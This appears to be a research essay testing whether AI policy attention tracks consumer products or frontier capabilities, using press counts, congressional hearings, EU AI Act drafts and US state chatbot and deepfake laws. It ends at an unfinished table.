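# Does Governance Attention Follow Consumer AI Products or Frontier Capabilities?

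## The claim and how it can be tested

AI governance is the making and enforcing of rules for artificial intelligence through laws, agency standards and regulatory inquiries. Officials have limited time and cannot make rules for something they have not noticed. A common view is that they notice AI products the public can use and overlook more capable systems inside the companies that build them. The standard example of such a product is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney in AI Frontiers, argues that policymakers debate chatbots and deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images or recordings) while "the real frontier of AI is unfolding behind closed doors".

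Testing this claim requires defining three terms. A consumer product is an AI system that ordinary people can use directly, such as a chatbot or an image app. A frontier capability is something only the most advanced AI systems at a given time can do, whether or not the public can use them. Governance attention is the time officials and legislators spend on a subject, as seen in hearings, speeches, bills, laws, inquiries and emergency meetings. Press coverage is related but separate, since journalists may write a great deal about a system that no official discusses.

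### Two claims in one

The view combines a product claim, that consumer products draw governance attention, with a neglect claim, that frontier capabilities without a product do not. Evidence for the product claim is not evidence for the neglect claim, because a legislature that held twenty hearings on chatbots might also have held twenty on models that had never been used outside a laboratory.

The neglect claim also has an absolute and a comparative version. The absolute version is that officials ignore capabilities that have no product, and a single emergency meeting about an unreleased model is enough to refute it. The comparative version is that a capability draws less attention without a product than it would with one. This version is more interesting and is consistent with a few such meetings, but testing it requires a comparison, not just an example.

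Comparisons go wrong most easily when they don't separate using a system from knowing about it. Anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT, and anyone who follows the news has heard of it, but the public can neither use a secret model nor know that it exists. If officials react to ChatGPT and ignore the secret model, either difference could be the reason. To tell them apart, we need to look at a system that outsiders have heard of but cannot use.

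### From training to public release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of data to build its abilities. The model may then go into internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. At this stage the model does real work, such as writing the company's code. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected organisations. A public release makes it available to everyone, often as a consumer product.

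According to the essay in AI Frontiers, the models behind the best-known chatbots each spent months inside their companies before release, and some systems may never be released. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without any single moment of deployment. They also note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for internal use. Even after a public release, then, staff may have access to versions that the public does not.

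Disclosure, when outsiders learn that a capability exists, can come at any of these stages. Sometimes the company announces a result from a model it is not ready to sell. In August 2025, for example, outsiders already knew of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition, though its release was still months away. Disclosure can also come through a leak. AI Frontiers recounts that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal language models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In other cases, something goes wrong during testing and the people affected find out.

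When a developer discloses a model before the public can use it, the two dates can be compared. If hearings and speeches increase at disclosure, that is evidence against the neglect claim for that model. If they increase only once people can use it, that supports the claim, and a difference in capability is unlikely to explain the increase because the model is much the same on both dates.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

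A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it broadly, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. Under Thomas Birkland's later, narrower definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event, such as an oil spill, is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable area or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously.

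A product launch is a poor fit for the term "focusing event". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reserves the term for unexpected events that the major players cannot plan for their own advantage, whereas companies plan launches to benefit themselves. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that OpenAI carefully staged. Under Birkland's stricter definition, the theory gives no reason to expect products to attract more attention than frontier capabilities. An accident with an unreleased model is a better candidate than the launch of the most popular chatbot, provided the public hears of it when officials do, which rules out a confidential briefing to a minister.

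The concept of a focusing event also invites circular reasoning. Birkland concedes that, under his own theory, nobody can tell how much focal power an event had until its effects appear. But if an event counts as focusing because it drew attention, calling it a focusing event can't explain that attention. A test can avoid this by describing the event first (how sudden it was, whom it harmed) and looking at the hearings afterwards. Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event, so any verdict on the laws that follow a 2026 event is an early one.

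*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then dramatic events bring "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that a solution is near. People come to see what the solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. If he was right, a burst of attention is poor evidence that a danger has just appeared.

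He also thought that the institutions created during the burst outlast it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas, including defence and transport, organisational activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it. Excitement over a chatbot could likewise leave behind offices whose staff later notice an unreleased model. Attention in 2026 to a capability without a product may therefore be partly due to a product from 2022, and the cases are not independent.

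### Four explanations of what draws attention

Even if officials respond to products, public use may not be the reason. Popular products can also harm people, they often come from famous companies, and governments see them as part of an economic or military competition.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who analysed 3.8 million tweets from ChatGPT's first two months, argue that first-hand experience may turn an abstract technology into something voters and legislators have opinions about. Public access was evidently not enough by itself, because DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image generator, drew considerably less discussion. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT drew more because text matters to more occupations than images do, people find machine-written text harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave it extra weight.

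*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) partly links public tweets to governance attention. Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets on AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019, and found that public attention predicted later attention in Congress. This suggests that Congress follows public interest in AI, but because the data predate ChatGPT, it does not show that product use creates that interest. If public use drives governance attention, that attention should track the number of users and stay low for AI systems people cannot try, however capable they are.

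Officials may respond to harm when it falls on identifiable victims, people a journalist can name. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) traces several early shifts in AI policy to high-profile incidents involving discrimination, surveillance or a lack of transparency, including the pushback against algorithms that the UK used in selecting visa applicants. Officials, not applicants, were the users of that system. This explanation predicts little attention for a popular app that hurts nobody and a great deal for an unreleased model that hurts identifiable people. Schiff found that public tweets about AI ethics had no special influence on Congress, while tweets about AI and the economy did. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a general worry about ethics is different from concern for a named victim.

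Disclosure by a source officials trust may be enough to get their attention. If so, a system no outsider can use would draw attention as soon as a respected laboratory or government institute described what it could do, while the same claim from an unknown company would draw little. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary finding is that academics steered the debate while politicians stayed relatively silent. Experts can evidently steer debate in the press, but the politicians' silence gives little reason to think they followed.

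**Organised interests and geopolitics.** Lobbies press for attention when they have something to gain or lose, and governments watch their rivals. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, legislators in the United States emphasised defence, those in Singapore economic innovation and workforce development, and those in the European Union ethical governance. Each group fitted the same product to its own concerns. If this explanation is right, a capability with military or intelligence value should interest security officials even if consumers never use it. Some of that interest would be hard to observe. Schiff cites the older idea of "board room politics", in which bureaucrats and industry settle complex questions among themselves because the public is not following.

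More than one of these explanations can hold in the same case. To tell them apart, one has to check when attention began (at disclosure, at release or at the first harm), whom legislators invited to testify, and which systems a bill would cover.

### What the measures of attention capture

Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, reviewed 19 studies of whether the news media set the political agenda. Almost half found a strong effect and four found hardly any. Part of the disagreement arose because the studies measured different things. All the studies that found strong effects measured a symbolic agenda, meaning what politicians say in public, whereas research on laws and spending found much weaker effects. A politician can respond to news coverage with a speech the same day, but a law needs drafting and votes. *Essays on Policy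 Dynamics* introduces a paper by Bryan Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson with a similar theory, that institutions reflect public priorities more strongly when institutional friction is low.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Press counts | How much journalists write about a subject, day by day | Whether any official reacted; reporters sometimes follow a bill instead of prompting it |
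| Hearing witnesses | Whose expertise or experience legislators want on the record | Closed briefings |
| Speeches | Quick shifts in what legislators talk about | Whether anything comes of the talk |
| Bills | The particular systems and harms a legislator wants to regulate | The chance of passage; introducing a bill costs little |
| Enacted laws | Attention strong enough to win votes | Recent concerns, and bills that narrowly failed |
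| Executive action | Orders, inquiries and emergency meetings, sometimes within days | Whatever officials keep confidential |

Legislators have had four years to respond to ChatGPT but only months to respond to a capability disclosed in 2026. A count of enacted laws would therefore favour the claim that attention follows consumer products, even if officials cared equally about frontier capabilities.

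Counts of AI mentions also depend on the counting rules. In *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the US figure includes the reading of a bill in Congress, while the British and Canadian figures count individual comments or remarks, so the levels are not comparable across countries. The counts also don't show what was said about AI. *When Politicians Talk AI* records a steep surge in AI discussion after ChatGPT in every legislature it covers, including the EU's. Yet *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German research institute CAIS of a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, reports that the narratives in the Parliament's documents barely changed between 2020 and 2024. Members may well have talked about AI far more while telling much the same story about it, and finding out which systems they had in mind requires reading what they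 said.

### The selection problem

A secret capability produces no articles or hearings for researchers to find, so they cannot include it in a sample. According to Kwon and Casper, once a company releases a system externally, users report problems, researchers analyse it and journalists cover it. Internal use generates no such signals, and regulators have no reliable way to find out for themselves which systems exist.

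For fully secret systems, the neglect claim is trivially true, at least of officials whom the company has not told, because they cannot hold a hearing on a model they don't know exists. Their silence doesn't show whether they would have cared had they known. Much of what worries Acharya and Delaney falls into this untestable category. Real cases can settle only the narrower question of whether officials who know about a capability neglect it because the public cannot use it.

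The unreleased capabilities that become public are not a representative sample. Companies announce results they want people to admire, and incidents reveal systems by causing harm, so both are likely to be more newsworthy than an ordinary model in internal use. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how much attention capabilities get without a product. If officials neglected even these capabilities, that would strongly support the neglect claim. If they responded, that would show only that they notice capabilities revealed by an announcement or an incident, and they might still miss a model used for research inside a company.

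## ChatGPT and the rise in press and legislative attention

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and within days it had more than a million users. Over the following year, press coverage of AI and the number of witnesses testifying about AI before the US Congress increased several-fold. At launch, the model behind ChatGPT was already months old, and OpenAI had trained a better one. The release therefore expanded public access to AI far more than it advanced AI capabilities.

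### The models were older than the product

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model that appeared in 2020. According to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a set of interviews with people who worked on it, OpenAI offered its models to developers through an application programming interface (API), which let them build the models into their own software. In January 2022 the company added InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. OpenAI did not market these models to the general public, but GPT-3 had reached newspaper readers by September 2020, when The Guardian published an opinion piece that its editors had assembled from the model's output.

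OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further for a particular purpose) from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. The trade publication AIwire (2022) noted a week after the launch that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. However, developers had been paying for months to use text-davinci-002, which OpenAI later listed as part of the series. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled that the team had added some conversational data and adjusted the training a bit, and that it did not want to oversell the result as a fundamental advance.

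GPT-4 was further along than outsiders knew. It finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's launch, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested and adjusted it until March 2023 and announced it on 14 March. The same day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing search chatbot, which it had opened to some users on 7 February, had been running on GPT-4 all along, so people had been using a frontier model for five weeks without knowing it.

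These dates limit what anyone can conclude from officials' behaviour that winter. Officials could not have responded to GPT-4, because OpenAI had not yet announced it. GPT-3 is a better test because it had been publicly known for more than two years before ChatGPT, but it was a weaker model and getting good results from it took some skill. The closest match in capability is text-davinci-002, which few people outside software development had heard of.

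### Press coverage

For Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, Columbia University's Tow Center counted online stories in the Media Cloud database and mentions in a TV news archive. Journalists noticed ChatGPT early, but online coverage picked up only about two months after the launch, in January and February 2023. Around that time, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added its chatbot to Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began running almost daily stories at about the same time, with business channels ahead of general cable news.

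Press coverage of ChatGPT rose later than public discussion, which was already heavy in December, according to the tweets that Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed. The holidays may explain part of the delay, but the timing also suggests that competition between very large companies made ChatGPT a bigger story than its popularity alone had. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained to Columbia Journalism Review that companies' own claims tend to lead coverage of the technology. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suspected that journalists wrote so much partly because ChatGPT affected their own work, a motive that legislators would not share.

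Six months after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots were getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked. Yet in an April 2023 Fox News poll, about half of voters said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. Evidently, a product can get heavy press coverage even if most people have not tried it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) measured coverage of AI as a whole, using 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles were published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The abstract describes a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a factor of 6.4.

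Even 6.4 may be a little high, because the researchers found the articles through Google searches. They acknowledge signs that Google favours recent results but doubt that this seriously distorted the sample. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch, either because Fox had almost ignored AI until then or because the search missed older pages.

Coverage of AI that didn't mention ChatGPT also grew. At nearly every site, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mention ChatGPT by name. If that range holds for the whole sample, roughly 210 to 420 articles a month discussed AI without mentioning ChatGPT, or 1.6 to 3.2 times as many as the 132 a month on AI of any kind in the earlier period. Many of these articles are probably about rival chatbots, so the increase isn't all evidence of interest in AI apart from products.

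The same data offer limited evidence of how the press treated more speculative AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of all AI coverage stayed at about 1.9 percent.

Consumer products also shaped AI coverage before ChatGPT. In a study by Ryazanov and colleagues of how journalists described AI in human terms, more than a fifth of the sentences from before the launch came from stories about what an image generator "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60 or 70. OpenAI and others had opened such generators to users in the summer of 2022.

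Press coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT's launch. Two coders each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 percent for one coder and from 31 to 67.5 percent for the other. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuse, such as fraud, and vague warnings about AI roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. Articles also referred more often to people in positions of power, including lawmakers. Some of these articles reported what politicians had already said, which makes it harder to treat the press as the cause of political attention.

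Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that three leading US newspapers took a cautious tone and emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures. We would expect this coverage if the product claim is right, since the press has no everyday uses to report for a model that nobody outside a company uses.

### Speeches and hearings

Legislators also began to talk about AI more. *When Politicians Talk AI* found this increase in debates held from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), the researchers ran the transcripts through BERTopic, software that groups passages with similar meanings, and two people then independently sorted the results into themes. Concerns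 about ethics and regulation accounted for most of the increase.

Domestic politics is unlikely to explain a simultaneous rise in four such different places. But Swiss legislators' engagement remained limited, even though people in Switzerland could use ChatGPT as easily as Americans could. Public access may explain when the rise began, but not its size in each country.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress: 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2023 and 2025 figures are 7.3 and 5.7 times the 2022 figure. Part of the rise might have happened without ChatGPT, since the numbers were already growing. They grew by an average of 29 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, and at that rate Congress would have heard about 23 witnesses in 2023 and 39 in 2025. The actual numbers were 5.6 and 2.6 times as high.

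These are counts of people, not hearings, so larger panels would raise them even if committees met no more often. The comparison with 2022 may also overstate the increase, because 2022 was an election year, when members spend more time campaigning. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a sevenfold rise.

The timing of the hearings fits the claim that attention follows consumer products better than their subjects do. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke about general AI governance and 74 about national security and defence. In the House of Representatives, 49 witnesses addressed national security, while only 20 addressed user risks, rights and protections. These totals include the years before ChatGPT, but 2023 and 2025 alone account for 233 witnesses across all subjects. A consumer product may have brought AI to Congress's attention, but the hearings were not limited to its effects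 on consumers.

The mix of witnesses also changed. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent and academics' from 26 to 15 percent. Staff of frontier developers are among the few people who could tell a committee about an unreleased model. More industry witnesses could help Congress learn about such models, but only if the companies choose to discuss them.

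New laws came later, as one would expect if passing a law is harder than giving a speech. US states passed fewer than 10 AI-related bills in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Stanford HAI counts only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the true number is probably higher. The number of federal AI regulations rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, most sharply after 2022. This count includes executive orders, such as President Biden's of October 2023.

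### What politicians said, and who led the debate

The European Parliament talked about AI more after ChatGPT, but its narratives barely changed. According to CAIS's summary of Goldmann and Plümer's study, those narratives present AI as a promising technology that coordinated regulation can govern. For a related paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives from 18 European Parliament documents and 25 German Bundestag documents. In both parliaments, the most common type was a "story of control", in which AI poses problems that policy can manage. The next most common type was a story of improvement in the European Parliament and a story of decline in the Bundestag.

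Eighteen documents over five years are not many for detecting a change at a particular moment, and formal documents may change more slowly than speeches because members negotiate the wording. Still, the finding is plausible, since the Parliament had already worked on AI for years and formed a view of it. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, likewise treat the EU's approach from 2019 to 2025 as a single approach, and they say it echoes the technology industry's faith in technical solutions.

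Bruinsma and colleagues studied the Swedish debate by searching opinion pages from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023, close to when the Tow Center saw online coverage pick up. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15 and politicians 14, although the study's breakdown by type of risk includes only 12 pieces by politicians. Nine of those 12 made no argument about risk. None of the 12 was about long-term or existential risk, which was the subject of eight pieces by academics.

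Swedish politicians could use ChatGPT as easily as Swedish academics could, so access doesn't explain who wrote. Politicians who didn't write for newspapers may still have addressed AI in parliament or in committee, whereas an academic who wants to influence policy has fewer options and may well turn to a newspaper. The researchers also point out that the EU, not Sweden, was leading AI regulation, which gave national politicians less reason to take a position.

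### Does public attention lead Congress?

If products influence legislators through the public, public interest should rise before political interest does. Schiff tested this with weekly counts of tweets from 2017 to 2019. His first model accounted for the existing trend in each series and compared the public and Congress within the same week. When public tweets about AI were one standard deviation above normal, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22.4 percent. A similar increase in tweets from Congress went with only 2.4 percent more tweets from the public, while one in New York Times articles went with 13.1 percent more tweets from Congress.

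Schiff also fitted a model that used data from two weeks to predict the week after, because a comparison within one week cannot show who moved first. In that model, public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no such influence on the public. This makes AI somewhat unusual, because an earlier study of 100 policy topics that Schiff cites found that the general public did not lead Congress.

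The "public" in this study is people who used the hashtag #AI, and they are probably more interested in technology than the average voter. Schiff also warns against a causal reading, partly because his models leave out focusing events, such as a striking company announcement. Enthusiasts might tweet about the announcement the same day and members of Congress a week later, without either group influencing the other. The launch of ChatGPT was such an event, so a similar pattern after November 2022 would not prove that public use persuaded legislators to act.

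Members of Congress also became interested in AI as a matter of national power before there was a popular chatbot, and the public did not seem to share that interest. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of members' AI tweets about geopolitical competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter. Public tweets on the subject had no detectable effect on members' tweets.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

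All the evidence on ChatGPT's effect compares a period before the launch with a period after it. This is enough to date a change and measure its size. It also counts against some explanations, such as the idea that capability alone drew attention. If that were so, interest should have risen when GPT-3 appeared or when developers gained access to the later models, and Congress probably would not have waited until 2023.

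But nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT, and other events that year may also have affected attention to AI. A new US Congress took office in January, Google announced Bard in February, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March. Later in March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. ChatGPT probably helped to bring about several of these events, but a legislator who held a hearing because of the open letter was responding to a warning from experts about future models, not to a product. A yearly count of witnesses can't distinguish such hearings from those prompted by ChatGPT itself.

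Ryazanov and colleagues say their method does not establish formal causality, but they think ChatGPT's release almost certainly caused the massive increase in coverage. It seems likely that the release also increased legislative attention. The rise is much larger than the earlier trend, and it appears in several countries and in measures that different researchers built differently.

It is much less clear which feature of ChatGPT caused the rise in attention. Its release both gave people access to a capable language model and showed them that such models existed, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Comparing legislatures in places with and without access to ChatGPT would help, but all four places that *When Politicians Talk AI* covers had access.

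The case of GPT-3 suggests that public knowledge of a capability is not enough to draw much attention. Outsiders could know about the model from 2020, but most had no simple way to use it, and Congress still heard only 18 AI witnesses in 2022. The evidence is limited because GPT-3 was not as good as ChatGPT or as widely reported.

### The EU AI Act before and after the launch

Drafts of a law can show more precisely what changed, because each records what officials wanted to regulate at the time. The EU began writing its Artificial Intelligence Act before ChatGPT's release and finished it afterwards. According to *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, an expert group advised the European Commission in 2019. In a later public consultation, civil society favoured strict rules, while technology companies wanted to avoid excessive ones. The Commission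 then proposed the law, and the Council of the EU (representing national governments) and the European Parliament each amended it before agreeing on a final text.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | Timing relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules | Before |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Mentions general-purpose systems, but largely exempts them | Before |
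| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Adds duties for systems that customers may use for high-risk purposes | Before |
| December 2022 | Council position | Keeps such duties, but the Commission would decide later how they apply | Agreed before, adopted six days after |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Creates separate duties for "foundation models", with extra ones for generative AI | After |
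| March to May 2024 | Final Act | Sets duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" | After |

The Commission's proposal based its rules on what a system was for. An AI system that sorted job applications, for instance, would have counted as high-risk, and its provider would have had to meet strict requirements. The proposal also covered chatbots, whose providers would have had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. A model like GPT-3 did not fit this scheme because it has no single purpose. If its developer sold it to a company that sorts job applications, the duties would fall mainly on that company, which knows much less about the model.

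National governments saw this problem at least a year before ChatGPT. Member states' ambassadors agreed the text of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, before the launch, and ministers adopted it unchanged on 6 December. The text defined general-purpose systems broadly, with examples including image recognition, translation and question answering. Providers could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions.

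This history is evidence against the absolute version of the neglect claim, since officials spent months on how to regulate general-purpose AI before most of the public had used a general-purpose chatbot. But it is little help in judging how officials respond to secret models. Developers could already buy access to GPT-3, so the drafters were dealing with a commercial product that had few ordinary users.

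After ChatGPT launched, the Parliament went much further than the Council. Its position of 14 June 2023 required developers of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that their output was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These additional duties closely match that year's public arguments about chatbots and image generators. But the Parliament had not settled its position when ChatGPT appeared, so it might have strengthened the Council's text anyway.

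Despite public attention, binding rules for foundation models were not inevitable. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, built such models, and all three governments worried about European competitiveness. Negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding rules. According to Stanford HAI, the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with them dates from July 2025, and the obligations began on 2 August 2025.

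Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Neither the Council's position nor the Parliament's had included the final version of this stricter tier. If negotiators created this tier because of ChatGPT, a consumer product led to rules aimed at frontier capabilities.

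The Act assigns models to the stricter tier mainly by training compute, not popularity. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, about 32 times the 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> that OpenAI reported for GPT-3. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the number of users is one of the factors it considers. A model with few users can therefore fall in the stricter tier once its developer puts it on the EU market, and a very popular chatbot can fall outside it unless the Commission designates the underlying model.

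## Companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and the DeepSeek app in legislatures

ChatGPT's launch got legislators talking about AI, but US states passed few chatbot laws until 2025. By then, parents had begun suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children. The timing suggests that legislators were responding more to visible harm than to public use.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot simulates a continuing relationship with its user, such as a friendship or romance. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide that year, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 such cases by March 2026, mostly from parents.

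New York passed a companion-chatbot law as part of its budget in May 2025, and California passed one that October. Both laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The Raine family sued too late to prompt New York's law, and California's bill was already before the legislature by then. The earlier Garcia case could have influenced both laws.

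According to the Future of Privacy Forum, plaintiffs complained in court filings of designs that make users emotionally dependent and of missing age checks and parental controls. In 2026, legislators in states including Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Georgia then proposed restrictions on the same kinds of design. Advocacy groups may have given ideas to both the plaintiffs and the legislators, but the bills still address particular reported harms.

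In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and 14 new laws by 1 July. Democrats fully controlled the government in six of the states that passed these laws, and Republicans in eight. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

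California and New York went further in the autumn. On 10 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a California law named after Adam Raine. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the law. Six months earlier, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no bill that required session limits.

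New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second chatbot law on 28 October. It prohibits 12 categories of "unsafe" features for minors, including encouragement of self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Hochul, who was running for re-election (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), justified the law by citing "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*). In November she signed a five-year ban on selling AI-enabled children's toys (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*).

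Public use alone doesn't explain this timing. Anyone could use Character.AI or ChatGPT by the end of 2022, yet the Future of Privacy Forum dates legislators' interest in chatbots to 2025. Legislators can introduce bills quickly, even though passing them is slow, and most state legislatures held sessions in both 2023 and 2024. Some earlier laws did touch on chatbots, such as Utah's 2024 rules on disclosing the use of generative AI, but the surge came only after people could name victims.

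These laws apply to systems that companies offer to users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws they studied cover AI that holds ongoing conversations with users, and 11 of them, all except Hawaii's, exempt chatbots for business purposes. Connecticut's law comes closest to regulating a capability, because it forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions, but a company could use the same model internally without breaking that rule.

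### Sexual deepfakes

The victim of a sexual deepfake often hasn't used the product that made it. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the person in the photograph may learn of it only when the image circulates. Compared with chatbot laws, laws against such images are therefore better evidence that legislators respond to harm, not just to users' complaints. These laws also have little to do with frontier capabilities, since nudification apps can run on older image generators that anyone can download.

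States acted on deepfakes before they acted on companion chatbots. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images without consent to cover fabricated images. By 2025, deepfakes were the most common subject of state AI laws. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 AI laws enacted that year, 67 of them on deepfakes. Most of these laws punish the people who make or share the images, but some also apply to websites. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a Texas law gives sites 72 hours to remove sexual deepfakes after a reasonable request.

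Congress followed with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. A Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her campaigned for the bill. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Congress held many hearings on AI governance and national security from 2023 to 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists the Act as the only federal law from those years with implications for private AI developers and users.

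The EU's original AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes but did not ban sexual ones. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after users used its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. EU legislators then added a ban on nudification apps to the Act. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

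The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. These duties will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A rejected applicant may never learn that AI was involved. The EU thus sped up its response to a harm with visible victims while delaying rules on harms that are harder to see. However, the postponed duties are not rules for frontier models, and the obligations for general-purpose models were already in force.

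### Frontier-model laws in the same sessions

California and New York also passed the first two state laws on frontier models in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which require developers to manage and report catastrophic risks. No state had enacted another by 1 July 2026, but Illinois legislators had passed a bill that adds yearly outside audits, and it has since become law. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with such laws, so Illinois's appears to be the only one enacted in 2026.

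| Count | Period | All AI laws | Chatbot laws | Frontier-model laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
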